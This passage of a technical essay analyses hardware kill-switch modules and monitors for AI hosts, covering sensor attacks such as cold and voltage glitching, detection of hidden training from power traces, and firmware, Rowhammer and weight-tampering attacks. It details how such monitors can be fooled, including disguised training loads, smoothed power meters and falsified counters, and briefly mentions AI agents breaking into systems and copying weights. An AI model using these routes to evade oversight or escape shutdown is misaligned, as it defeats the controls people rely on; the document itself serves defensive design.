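In the 2025 version of the paper, Mitard and colleagues propose circuits that detect and respond to an attack without a clock. The examples they cite were still research designs that nobody had manufactured. They also suggest routing the chip's supply through the inner layers of the circuit board, so that an attacker would have to drill to reach it and might damage the board. Another option is to put the board in a tamper-sensing housing.

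By the later version, the researchers had built and tested an improved clock detector with an asynchronous reset, which clears the secret without waiting for a clock edge. Ruhr University Bochum (2025), where one of the researchers works, presented the fix as suitable for both existing and future FPGAs. Customers can add the circuit by reconfiguring an FPGA, whereas the manufacturer of a fixed chip would have to redesign the chip.

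AMD advises concerned customers to use this kind of defence and believes it can work, but has not confirmed that it does. In its December 2025 update, the company considered two of its product families affected and was still investigating twelve others. The twelve included Versal, the family for which AMD later announced the tamper-resistant chips described above.

Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) gives the same advice. The company considers theft of the keys that protect a chip's configuration extremely unlikely, partly because customers usually program the chip in a trusted location. This is less reassuring for a kill switch, because a module that accepts updates after delivery may have to install them while an adversary has it.

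The improved detector failed in the cold. *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an AMD FPGA running a reduced version of OpenTitan. At room temperature, it detected a sudden drop in voltage and erased the key, but at −36°C it missed the same drop and the key survived. The detector sends the clock signal through a chain of small delays and raises the alarm when the signal stops changing along the chain. In many modern chips, cold makes transistors switch more slowly, so the chain took longer to show that the clock had stopped. The chip also had a temperature alarm, but the researchers had set it to go off at −40°C, as a designer might for equipment that has to work in the Arctic.

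They heated the detector by surrounding it with 1,500 small oscillators that switch on in the cold. The oscillators raised the chip's temperature from −29 to about −22.5°C, enough for the detector to work again, but they also raised the core's power draw from 30 to about 323 milliwatts. Under that load, the battery in the earlier example, at 3 volts, would last about nine hours, so the heater is practical only with outside power.

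Dana and colleagues also cooled three chips with liquid nitrogen, and their clocks stopped between about −100 and −176°C. On one chip, the temperature and voltage readings stayed at their last values while the chip continued to cool, so the record looked normal. On another, the sensor gave impossible readings after warming up, but the high-temperature alarm did not go off. A module should therefore treat readings that never change, or that are physically impossible, as signs of tampering. It needs a separate circuit to do this, because a chip whose clock has stopped can't check itself.

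A module in a data centre can be set to erase its keys at a much higher temperature than one in the Arctic. In this experiment, heating the chip to −22.5°C was enough to restore detection, so a module that erased its keys at 0°C would have responded more than 20 degrees before the weakness appeared. This margin applies to one chip and one layout. In some older technologies, heat rather than cold slows circuits, so an attacker would warm the module instead. The margin would then be narrower, because an AI host is already hot.

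A 0°C limit could trigger the module accidentally during delivery, since a van can easily get colder than that in winter. The authoriser could load the operating keys only after the module reaches the data centre, so that an accidental trigger in transit would erase nothing the host needs.

### Seven conditions to monitor

An attacker can change more than temperature and voltage. The normal ranges in the table are typical of ordinary data-centre equipment, and a designer would have to measure them at the actual site.

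| Condition | Normal range | Sensor | What a deliberate disturbance aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air enters servers at about 18 to 27°C; chips run much hotter | Diode on the chip, or a heat-sensitive resistor | Slower defences, longer-lasting memory, or a false alarm |
| Voltage | Within about 5% of the set value | Comparator, or a converter that takes readings | An error that skips a security check, or a frozen chip |
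| Clock | Within about 0.01% of the set frequency | Second oscillator, or a chain of delays | Errors, or a licence that lasts too long |
| Electromagnetic fields | Weak; ordinary equipment should tolerate about 3 volts per metre | Small coil or antenna | An error in one part of the chip, or a jammed radio sensor |
| Light | None inside a sealed housing | Photodiode | Changing or reading individual bits with a laser |
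| Vibration | Steady hum from fans, with jolts during repairs | Accelerometer | Usually a by-product of drilling or removal; also a false alarm |
| Ionising radiation | Natural background, with rare memory errors from cosmic rays | Radiation detector, or a count of memory errors | An X-ray image of the interior, or corrupted memory |

If a dead man's switch times a 24-hour licence with its own clock, an attacker who halves the clock's speed gives the host 48 hours. The module can detect this by comparing two oscillators, unless the attacker slows both by the same proportion. The two should be of different types, so that the same change in temperature or voltage affects them differently.

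A light sensor that reliably detects an open lid could miss an infrared laser altogether. Mitard and colleagues used a laser with a wavelength of 1,300 nanometres, long enough to pass through silicon without changing the stored bits. Ordinary photodiodes are also made of silicon, so they barely respond at that wavelength. Small oscillators on the chip can sometimes detect the heat from a laser, but one that the researchers watched through a microscope stopped working when they froze the chip.

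Vibration and radiation readings are weak evidence of tampering on their own. A trolley may have bumped the rack, and a single memory error is much more likely to come from a cosmic ray than from an attacker with an X-ray machine. Such readings are better used to trigger a check of the other sensors than to erase the keys.

### Active protection or testing alone

At level 3, the US government standard FIPS 140-3 lets manufacturers choose between environmental failure protection and environmental failure testing. With protection, circuits shut the module down or erase its keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. With testing, the module needs no such circuits, but a laboratory exposes it to temperatures and voltages outside that range and checks that its secrets stay safe. Level 4 requires environmental failure protection.

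Testing alone is simpler than adding sensors and avoids the false trips they can cause. But the laboratory learns only how the sample behaves under the conditions it tries. Lowering the voltage slowly wouldn't reveal a weakness to a drop that lasts 80 microseconds, and testing voltage at room temperature wouldn't reveal a weakness that appears at −36°C.

Active protection suits a module whose owner may be hostile, though it can have the same gaps in detection. In Dana and colleagues' combined attack, the chip had a working temperature alarm but never got cold enough to trigger it. A module that protects its secrets by shutting itself down could also leave the host running, unless the module uses a relay that needs power to stay closed.

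### Where to set the alarm

Every sensor has some random noise, and frequent readings give that noise many chances to cause a false trip. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and that its noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The module stops the host if a reading is more than six standard deviations, or six sigmas, from the average in either direction. The chance of this is about 2 in a billion per reading, but there are 86.4 million readings in a day:

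86,400,000 × 1.97 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.17 false trips a day

A single module would stop its host about every six days with no attacker involved, so 10,000 modules would cause about 1,700 false trips a day.

The designer can raise the limit or require three successive readings beyond it. The table shows the effect on 10,000 modules if all readings are independent.

| Rule for stopping the host | False trips across 10,000 modules |
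|---|---|
| One reading beyond 6 sigmas | 1,700 a day |
| One reading beyond 7 sigmas | About 2 a day |
| One reading beyond 8 sigmas | 1 every two and a half years |
| Three successive readings beyond 4 sigmas | 1 every four or five days |
| Three successive readings beyond 5 sigmas | 1 every 17,000 years |

The last row is too optimistic. Two temperature readings taken a millisecond apart will be almost identical, so the second adds very little information. If the air conditioning fails, thousands of successive readings may be too high in every module in the room at once. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because large disturbances are often more frequent than a bell curve predicts. A designer would need months of readings from real hosts before trusting any of these figures. Combining sensors of different types can help more than repeating readings from one sensor, as the discussion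 of failure rates below explains.

Waiting for three readings also makes the module miss short attacks. At 1,000 readings a second, the first and third are two milliseconds apart. A pulse that lasts 10 nanoseconds has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coinciding with even one reading. An 80-microsecond drop has an 8% chance, and if it freezes the module there may be no next reading.

Detecting such short pulses, which engineers call glitches, requires a circuit that works continuously. One type of glitch detector compares the supply voltage with a reference and stores an alarm as soon as the voltage crosses a limit. The other sends a test signal along a path slightly slower than the slowest one in the protected logic, so a disturbance that would cause errors in the logic should delay the test signal first. Raspberry Pi put glitch detectors in its RP2350 chip and invited the public to attack it, with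 results described below.

The second type is attractive because it measures whether the logic is about to fail, whatever the cause. But it works only if the same disturbance affects both the detector and the logic. A laser or a small electromagnetic coil can affect one part of the chip without reaching a detector elsewhere, so a large chip needs many detectors.

Fast detectors also pick up more noise. A detector that responds within 10 nanoseconds has roughly 100 million independent chances a second to trip by mistake. With a six-sigma limit, a single module would have about 17,000 false trips a day. Raising the limit to nine sigmas would reduce this to about one every seven weeks across all 10,000 modules. Changes in load are a bigger problem. An accelerator can go from idle to full load within microseconds, which causes a real dip in the supply. If the module shares that supply, its detector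 may trip during ordinary work. The module should therefore have its own voltage regulator and filter inside the housing.

### Could anyone prove that every attack is detected?

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to replace this kind of judgement with mathematical proof. They propose controlling AI with hardware that acts only if it can verify that the action meets a formal rule. One application is a kill switch that stops the hardware unless it keeps receiving short-lived tokens. The checking hardware must itself withstand tampering, so they ask for "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". A device might have sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and precise rules for when to warn other devices and when to delete secrets.

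They present this as a research challenge and recognise that an attacker could exploit destructive responses to disable hardware. Testing can't rule out every weakness. They argue that if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

But a proof applies to a model of the chip, which may leave out what the attacker uses. In the usual digital model, every signal is 0 or 1 and the logic works while the power is on. An engineer could prove in that model that a stopped clock always leads to erasure. Chypnosis defeats the real chip by using a voltage at which memory works but logic doesn't, which can't happen in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this problem and ask for ways to calculate how far a physical device can depart from its model. For an unrestricted attacker, that calculation would have to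 cover every combination of voltage, temperature, field and pulse length, as well as anything the attacker might do to the materials.

Even a perfect model wouldn't remove the ambiguity of a power cut. If an attack and an ordinary event produce exactly the same readings, any rule that raises the alarm for one also raises it for the other. A module that always raises the alarm provably detects every attack, so a useful proof must show both that the module detects attacks and that it limits false trips. No proof can guarantee both if the sensors can't distinguish the two events.

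Sensor noise also makes certain detection impossible. With a six-sigma limit, a disturbance that shifts the average reading by six sigmas has a 50% chance of being missed on any one reading. For a ten-sigma shift, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Elsewhere, Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that the probability of a bad outcome is below a given threshold, which is the strongest guarantee a noisy sensor could support.

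No sensor model could therefore justify the claim about every physically possible attack if the module also has to tolerate outages and repairs. A narrower claim is possible, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves speak of proving safety against "specified levels of attack". For example, an engineer might try to prove that, between 0 and 60°C, the module erases its keys before its logic stops working whenever the voltage drops more slowly than a stated rate. Testers could then look for a counterexample within those limits. The attack at −36°C falls outside them, so the engineer would also have to prove that the temperature alarm erases the keys before the module gets that cold.

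## Can the module recognise an abnormal computing load?

Voltage and temperature sensors monitor the module's own surroundings. A module could also measure how hard the host is working and stop it if the load is abnormal, but "abnormal" can mean at least four things:

- The host draws more power than its licence allows. A current sensor measures this directly.
- The host is working when it should be idle. This is usually easy to detect because an accelerator's power draw changes so much. An Nvidia H100 draws about 80% less power at idle than at its maximum, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks. For a 700-watt version, that is a drop to about 140 watts. Very light work might still pass as idling.
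- The host is training a model when it may only run a finished one. Both tasks keep the accelerator busy, but their power draw varies in different ways, so a physical sensor could in principle distinguish them.
- The host is doing something harmful within a permitted load. A model that writes malicious code does the same kind of arithmetic as one that writes a payroll program, so no power or heat sensor can tell them apart. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an authorised evaluation, and their load would probably have looked like any other use of a model.

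Most recent experiments are about detecting training, because some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs but still let people use finished models.

### How training affects the power supply

When a finished model processes a token (a word or part of a word), the data passes forward through the network once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) therefore estimates that training takes about three times as much energy as ordinary use for the same number of tokens.

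This ratio isn't much use to a module that doesn't know how many tokens the host has processed. Total energy is also a weak guide to the amount of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case a power record couldn't rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's whole declared capacity, although re-running the declared work could reduce the possible hidden work to about 6%.

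The timing of power changes is more informative. The optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, which causes a brief dip in the current. When many accelerators train one model together, they also alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle by Ko and Zhu, in which computing takes 55 to 80% of the time and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

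Real swings can be larger. *EasyRider* reports that the H100's 80% drop happens almost instantly when the accelerators communicate. If 50,000 of these chips dropped from 700 watts together, the site's demand would fall by

50,000 × 700 × 0.8 = 28 million watts

or 28 megawatts. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) gives swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The problem is serious enough that, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), electricity companies have begun to treat it as a threat to reliability.

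All of this happens in ordinary training, so a module that stopped its host after any sudden change in power would halt a legitimate training run almost immediately. A regular oscillation doesn't prove that a host is training either. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists real oscillations at about 11, 14.7 and 23 cycles a second, and explains that instability can come from interactions among a data centre's power converters as well as from its computing load.

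Equipment that protects the grid can also hide training from a meter. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply with capacitors, inductors and batteries that spreads each swing in power over 30 seconds or more. A meter on the grid side of the batteries would no longer detect a one-second cycle. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the accelerator side or adding a second one to the energy store, whose charging and discharging would follow the same cycle. A module mounted beside the accelerator would already be on that side.

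### Which readings could the host falsify?

The sampling rates for power and counters in the table come from the experiments. The other entries describe ordinary equipment.

| Signal | Sampling rate | Could the host falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the building or rack feed | About 10 readings a second | Not if the inspector owns the meter |
| Current in one accelerator's supply cable | 200,000 to 10 million readings a second | Not if an external probe measures it |
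| Heat | About once a second on the chip; the temperature itself changes slowly | Yes for the chip's own reading, no for a separate thermal camera |
| Network traffic | Once a second for totals; every packet with a tap on the cable | Yes for totals that the host reports, no for the tap |
| Performance counters, such as how busy the accelerator and its memory are | About once a second | Yes, unless the module has a protected way to read them |

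A sensor needs at least two readings in each cycle to follow it reliably. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a facility meter with two or more readings a second detected nearly all undisguised training, but one with a single reading a second detected only 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second also combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and it reduced detection to 32% even when the meter reported 20 times a second. An ordinary electricity meter that is accurate enough for billing could therefore be unsuitable for detecting training.

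Extremely fast sampling isn't necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current at 10 million readings a second and identified 97% of workloads correctly. When they reduced the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95%.

Performance counters give more kinds of information, but software on the host normally supplies them. A dishonest host could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections against this:

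- a path from the chip's sensors to the monitor that the host can't alter
- signatures and nonces on the readings, so that nobody can substitute or replay them
- a check when the monitoring software starts, so that nobody can replace it with a version that approves everything

A module with its own keys could provide the signatures and nonces, but only the accelerator's manufacturer could easily provide the protected path.

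An external probe avoids the host's software, but the owner could unclip it and attach it to another machine's cable. The experiments with external sensors assume that the operator can't interfere with the sensors. That assumption fails when the owner is the attacker, so a kill switch's protected housing would have to enclose the probe and the cable it measures, and cover every supply path. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured an accelerator's main supply cable but missed the current it drew through its slot on the circuit board.

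Detailed measurements can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a neural network's structure and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring AI must not leak the chip owner's intellectual property. Analysing the trace inside the module and releasing only the result would be safer, but it would make alarms harder for an inspector to investigate.

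### Experiments with power and counters

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists classifying computing workloads as an unsolved problem. Experiments published in 2026 have made progress, using different sensors and tests of success.

| Experiment | Hardware | Workloads | Main result | Result when the operator disguises training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models | About 150 | 98.2% of recordings correctly identified | 92% average detection of unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
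| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 17 language models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 99% detection for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One small language model and some non-AI work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of recordings detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None; a simulation | A data centre running training, fine-tuning and ordinary use | At least 96% detection in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% in five minutes; at least 87% over a day |

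Rahman and Tajdari's experiment covers the widest range of hardware, from a laptop GPU to the B200 for data centres. They recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified undisguised work with above 99% accuracy on a GPU model that it hadn't learned from. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. However, it misclassified 3.06% of the recordings without training as training.

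The 43–87% detection rates come from a difficult test, in which the evaders could study an earlier version of the classifier before disguising their loads. Once the researchers added those disguises to the classifier's training data, it detected all of them. An operator can make a load look ordinary, but this usually makes training slower or less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. That might deter a company that wants a competitive model, but not someone with plenty of stolen computing time.

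Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the hardest disguise, their weakest result, to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the dip during an optimiser update. Features averaged over the whole recording had often missed the dip because it occupied only about 1% of each recording.

But their classifiers transferred poorly to Kimpson's recordings, although both experiments used the same type of GPU and probe. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two classifiers, one that learned only from ordinary work and one that also learned from disguised training. On Kimpson's data, the first completely missed the hardest case of hidden training. The second detected it, but also misclassified as training every recording of the model only reading prompts. Kimpson's model was much smaller and his equipment sampled more slowly, so these results don't fairly rank the two methods. They do show that a module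 would need testing on the particular host and software it will monitor.

Kimpson's own detector learns to recognise only the permitted work, in this case reading prompts, writing answers and idling, and flags anything sufficiently different. An alarm starts when three out of five successive readings are abnormal. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, although in 47 of them an alarm from earlier activity was already on. The median delay for new alarms was three seconds.

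The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the GPU was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during that half-hour, but it is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour. The disguises also weren't designed to defeat this detector.

The detector depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed the hardest case of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They would also need several sessions, because in a rough check a detector set up with one day's recording flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Making these recordings is manageable for a host with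 three permitted workloads, but much harder for a cloud server whose customers change their programs every week.

### When real events are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for almost never happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator monitors 10,000 hosts and checks each one every minute. The chance of a false alarm is one in a million per check. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the expected number is

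10,000 × 1,440 × 0.000001 = 14.4 false alarms a day

That is 5,256 false alarms a year. If there is one real event a year and the detector always catches it, only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. The next table changes the false-alarm rate but keeps the other assumptions.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms across 10,000 hosts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06%, as in Rahman and Tajdari's test | 440,000 a day | 1 in 160 million |
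| 1 in 1,000 | 14,400 a day | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in a million | 14.4 a day | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 in a billion | About 5 a year | 1 in 6 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be about 1 in 5.3 billion. All of the experiments are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours would correspond to about 27,000 a day across 10,000 hosts, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate.

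A much larger share of alarms would be real if violations were common. With 1,000 real events a year, about one alarm in six would be real at the one-in-a-million false-alarm rate. False alarms may also come in groups, because a software update that changes the load could set off thousands of modules at once.

A detector can reduce false alarms by collecting evidence over time. Kimpson and colleagues do this with five-minute observations of a simulated data centre. They first calculate *p*, the chance that an innocent observation would look at least as suspicious as the current one. They convert this into a score,

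*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiply the scores together. An observation with a *p* of 0.01 scores 5, so four in a row give 625 and a fifth brings the total to 3,125. A more ordinary observation, with a *p* of 0.5, scores about 0.7 and reduces the total. The alarm goes off above 1,000. The average score for innocent observations is 1, and if they are independent, the chance that the total ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitoring continues.

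This method's drawback is delay. Against the most effective disguise, it detected 44% of simulated training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. That disguise also made a small model need 93% more computing to learn as much. A regulator can probably wait a day to discover a training run that lasts for weeks, but a day is too long for someone trying to stop an AI system from copying its weights in 13 minutes.

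### Should an alarm stop the host?

One person could investigate 14.4 false alarms a day in about seven hours, at half an hour each, but after dismissing thousands of them might dismiss a real alarm too. Stopping hosts automatically is much harder to justify. If all 10,000 hosts were working on one training run that needed every machine, a false alarm would interrupt it every 100 minutes on average, and false trips would do other harm as well.

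Load sensing is better suited to detecting unauthorised use than harmful intent. A licence can specify how much power a host may draw, when it must be idle and which workloads it may run, and the module can check its measurements against those rules. Harmful intent can't be defined in physical terms like these, and a harmful task may finish before the module has collected much evidence.

An alarm about unauthorised use can have an innocent explanation. Kimpson's detector raised alarms almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work and also flagged training that discarded every change to the model. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson and colleagues add that some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, may have a regular cycle like training's.

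The response should therefore depend on what the sensor has measured. Automatic stopping is reasonable if the average power stays well above a fixed limit for several seconds, or if a host draws hundreds of watts when its licence requires it to be idle. Averaging prevents a brief swing from triggering the stop. Test runs during maintenance would need a signed permit, as opening the housing does.

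Suspected training needs a slower response. The module could report it, slow the accelerator and ask the authoriser to withhold the next licence unless the operator can explain the load. With a one-hour licence, investigators would have up to an hour before the host stopped. To stop a harmful task within a permitted load, the module would need an order from people or software that can examine what the model is doing.

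## Can the module be subverted through software or its supply chain?

Stop orders, firmware updates and perhaps some sensor readings have to reach the module from outside. Each connection that carries them gives an attacker a way in that doesn't require touching the housing. These connections are the only way in for a remote intruder or an AI system on the host, unless they can recruit somebody to do physical work.

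| Path | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bus, a set of wires that several chips use to exchange data | Control of another chip on the bus | Block or change messages, or overwrite the module's memory if the bus allows it |
| Board management controller | A login, or a flaw that makes one unnecessary | Reset the module, cut its power or install other firmware |
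| Firmware updates | A signing key, or a flaw in the signature check | Replace the decision logic |
| Sensor data from the host | Administrator rights on the host | Make an abnormal load look normal, or the reverse |
| Debug port, which engineers use to inspect and control a chip | Usually a cable to the board, though on some servers the management controller can reach the port too | Read the module's memory or run other code on it |
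| Voltage and fan settings | Control of the management controller or the host's power software | Cause errors, overheating or permanent damage |

### Flaws in management controllers

*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used firmware for baseboard management controllers and built working attacks on nine. One flaw, in the code that handles login attempts, let an attacker who could connect to the controller run a program on it without a password. The firmware also lacked several protections that ordinary computers have had for years.

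The researchers used the controller to get into the host's operating system without its passwords. They could also turn off Secure Boot, which lets only signed software start. Nvidia reported the flaws to the firmware's supplier, American Megatrends (AMI), but any patch protects only the servers whose owners install it.

Criminals and spies use such flaws too. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed that another flaw in AMI's firmware let a remote attacker bypass the login. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities that June. Cyber Security News says it was reportedly the first management-controller flaw on the list.

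An attacker who gets into a controller may also be hard to remove. Binarly, another firmware security company, announced two flaws in Supermicro's controllers that let attackers install malicious firmware, which can survive when a data centre wipes a server for its next customer. These claims need independent confirmation because Binarly made them in a press release for a conference talk and sells tools for finding such flaws.

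A kill-switch module that takes its firmware from the management controller is therefore no safer than the controller. The module also shouldn't rely on the controller to cut the host's power, because an intruder could make the controller ignore the request. Letting the controller switch the module off is less dangerous if the relay needs power to stay closed, because an intruder who switched the module off would then stop the host rather than keep it running.

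### Altering a model through the server

Eclypsium showed in October 2026 that an attacker could change a model's answers through the hardware around it, as CNN reported in a story carried by Scripps News. The researchers altered the model's weights in memory. In one test, the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, its advice to a user with chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

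The attacker generally needs network access to the management controller or to a data processing unit (DPU), a chip with its own processors that handles networking and other data-centre tasks. Some security settings must also be off. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user notices nothing. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but believes that other manufacturers' hardware is vulnerable too.

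Two independent experts consulted by CNN found the results credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, a feature that lets a device read and write a computer's memory without going through the main processor. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections could block them. The fix therefore depends partly on configuration, which an operator can get wrong.

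The demonstration shows that a separate processor isn't enough if other devices can write to its memory, although the attack didn't target a kill switch. A load sensor probably wouldn't detect the attack either, because changing the weights doesn't change the amount of arithmetic.

### Memory errors caused by ordinary programs

Rowhammer attacks can change memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. The attacker's program accesses one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker only needs permission to run a program on the machine, and an AI agent may already have that permission.

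In 2025, researchers showed that they could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by flipping bits in its weights on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors.

ECC is only a partial fix. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC reduces performance by about 10% and only slows down a newer attack, which can give access to the host's main memory as well as the GPU's. Another team then bypassed ECC on four workstation GPUs and used an ordinary program's permissions to gain full control of the host. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026 and published in August, but TechRadar reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*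 that it had found no patch. The attack might also suit a saboteur, because on an A6000 with ECC on, it forced a reset about every two hours, which killed everything running on the GPU.

Sims writes that restricting the GPU's access to the host's memory can help, and that nobody has reported Rowhammer in a real attack. These experiments used cards with GDDR6 memory, so they don't show that the same methods would work on the largest AI accelerators, which generally use high-bandwidth memory. A module can avoid Rowhammer attacks from the host by keeping its program and keys in memory inside its own chip, where the host has no neighbouring rows to access.

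### Readings and settings that the host controls

A host can falsify its own performance counters, and an outsider can sometimes stop the readings altogether. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes a GPU's temperature, power draw and computing load for monitoring systems to collect. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed it to the internet without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). On hundreds of them, a flaw could let a stranger crash the monitoring service. Nvidia published a security bulletin in July 2026.

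A module that ignored missing readings would be unable to monitor the load after such a crash, while one that treated them as an alarm would let a remote attacker stop the host by causing one. The module therefore needs its own sensors for any reading that can trigger a stop, and the host's data should serve only as a clue for investigators.

Software can also affect the module's surroundings, because many servers let the management controller adjust the fans and voltage regulators. Too much voltage can permanently damage a processor, and too little can cause errors. In the experiments described earlier, Mitard and colleagues had to modify a board's power supply to freeze a chip. If software can change the voltage quickly enough, a remote intruder might be able to do the same without touching the board. The module's own regulator should therefore have limits fixed in hardware, and the accelerator's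 regulators should refuse settings outside a safe range.

### Reducing the ways in

A management controller typically runs a web server, a remote screen and keyboard, user accounts and an update service. Each has to handle messages from strangers, and any of them may contain a flaw. A kill-switch module needs much less. It could, for example, accept only a fixed message with these parts:

- 1 byte for the command
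- 8 bytes for the module's identity number
- 16 bytes for the nonce
- 64 bytes for the signature

The module would discard any message that wasn't exactly 89 bytes long and check the signature before acting on the command. This leaves little room for the kind of login flaw that Nvidia's researchers found, though the signature check itself must still process messages from anyone.

Such a small program is also a good candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every case, because an 89-byte message has 2⁷¹² possible values. But the proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification doesn't forbid restarting a stopped host with an old licence, a program that allows it can still pass verification.

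Data diodes, which are one-way links, can separate the module's outgoing reports from its incoming orders. Nobody can send anything back through the outgoing link, but an attacker can still send a malicious message through the incoming one, so data diodes work best with a minimal message format.

When the module starts, verified boot uses permanent code inside the chip to check the signature on the firmware before running it. This stops an intruder from installing unsigned firmware that survives a restart, but it doesn't catch an attack on firmware that is already running, and signed firmware can also contain flaws.

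An old version of the module's software with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. To prevent this, the module can store a minimum version number that can only increase, for example by burning fuses. But if the new version turns out to be faulty, the owner can't go back to the old one.

### What Titan and Sentry isolate

Google uses several of these defences in its servers. Its Titan chip sits between the memory that holds the startup firmware and the chips that load it, including the management controller and the main processor. Google (2024) says that a machine can't join its production systems unless the signatures on its startup software are valid. Titan can also block versions that Google has withdrawn, which prevents deliberate downgrades and accidental reinstallation of faulty firmware.

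Titan has its own power components and reset signals to keep it electrically independent of the rest of the machine. Google also leaves debug ports off its boards. But Google acknowledges that someone with physical access can tamper with the relatively slow bus connecting a separate security chip to the other chips. Google therefore also uses Caliptra, an open-source security block built into processors and accelerators.

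Titan controls which software starts and isn't designed as a kill switch. Google's systems are designed to keep services running, so if a security control powers off a machine, nearby machines take over its work. A dangerous model could therefore keep running unless the shutdown order also covered the replacement machines. Titan also protects machines for their owner, whereas a regulator's module might have to resist the owner.

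Sentry, which Nvidia announced in September 2026, is closer to a kill switch because it can block a running AI agent's requests or cut its communications. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes it as controlling agents' access requests, monitoring their activity and containing threats within milliseconds from "an isolated hardware security layer". According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, while the agents run on the host's main processors. Nvidia intends Sentry to keep working even if an agent escapes its software restrictions or somebody takes over the host.

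Nvidia also routes instructions for setting up the network through the DPU's own processor cores, according to its post on BlueField-4. Customers who rent the host can send data over the network but can't reach its management functions.

This separation is useful against an AI system on the host, but it makes the DPU a more valuable target. NVIDIA describes another BlueField monitor, Argus, that reads parts of the host's memory directly, without relying on the host's software. Eclypsium's attack used the same kind of access to change a model. An intruder who took over the DPU might be able to disable the monitor and alter the host's memory from there. Eclypsium says it has been working with NVIDIA to make the protections effective, but that their effectiveness depends on "how they are configured and used".

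The operator sets Sentry's rules, so Sentry offers little protection against an operator who wants to break them. Hardwareluxx also points out that Nvidia supplies both the machines that run the agents and the system that monitors them. A company-wide mistake, or a subverted employee with enough access, could therefore affect both.

### Should the module accept updates?

Anyone who can install an update can replace the module's decision logic with a version that ignores stop orders. But a module that accepts no updates keeps every flaw it shipped with. For example, AMI could repair the management controller flaws Nvidia found because the firmware was replaceable, but the flaws in Supermicro's controllers let attackers install their own firmware.

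Updates need the same protection against stolen signing keys as licences do, such as a quorum. The module could also wait a week before installing an update to give auditors time to examine it, but this delay would leave known flaws unpatched for at least a week.

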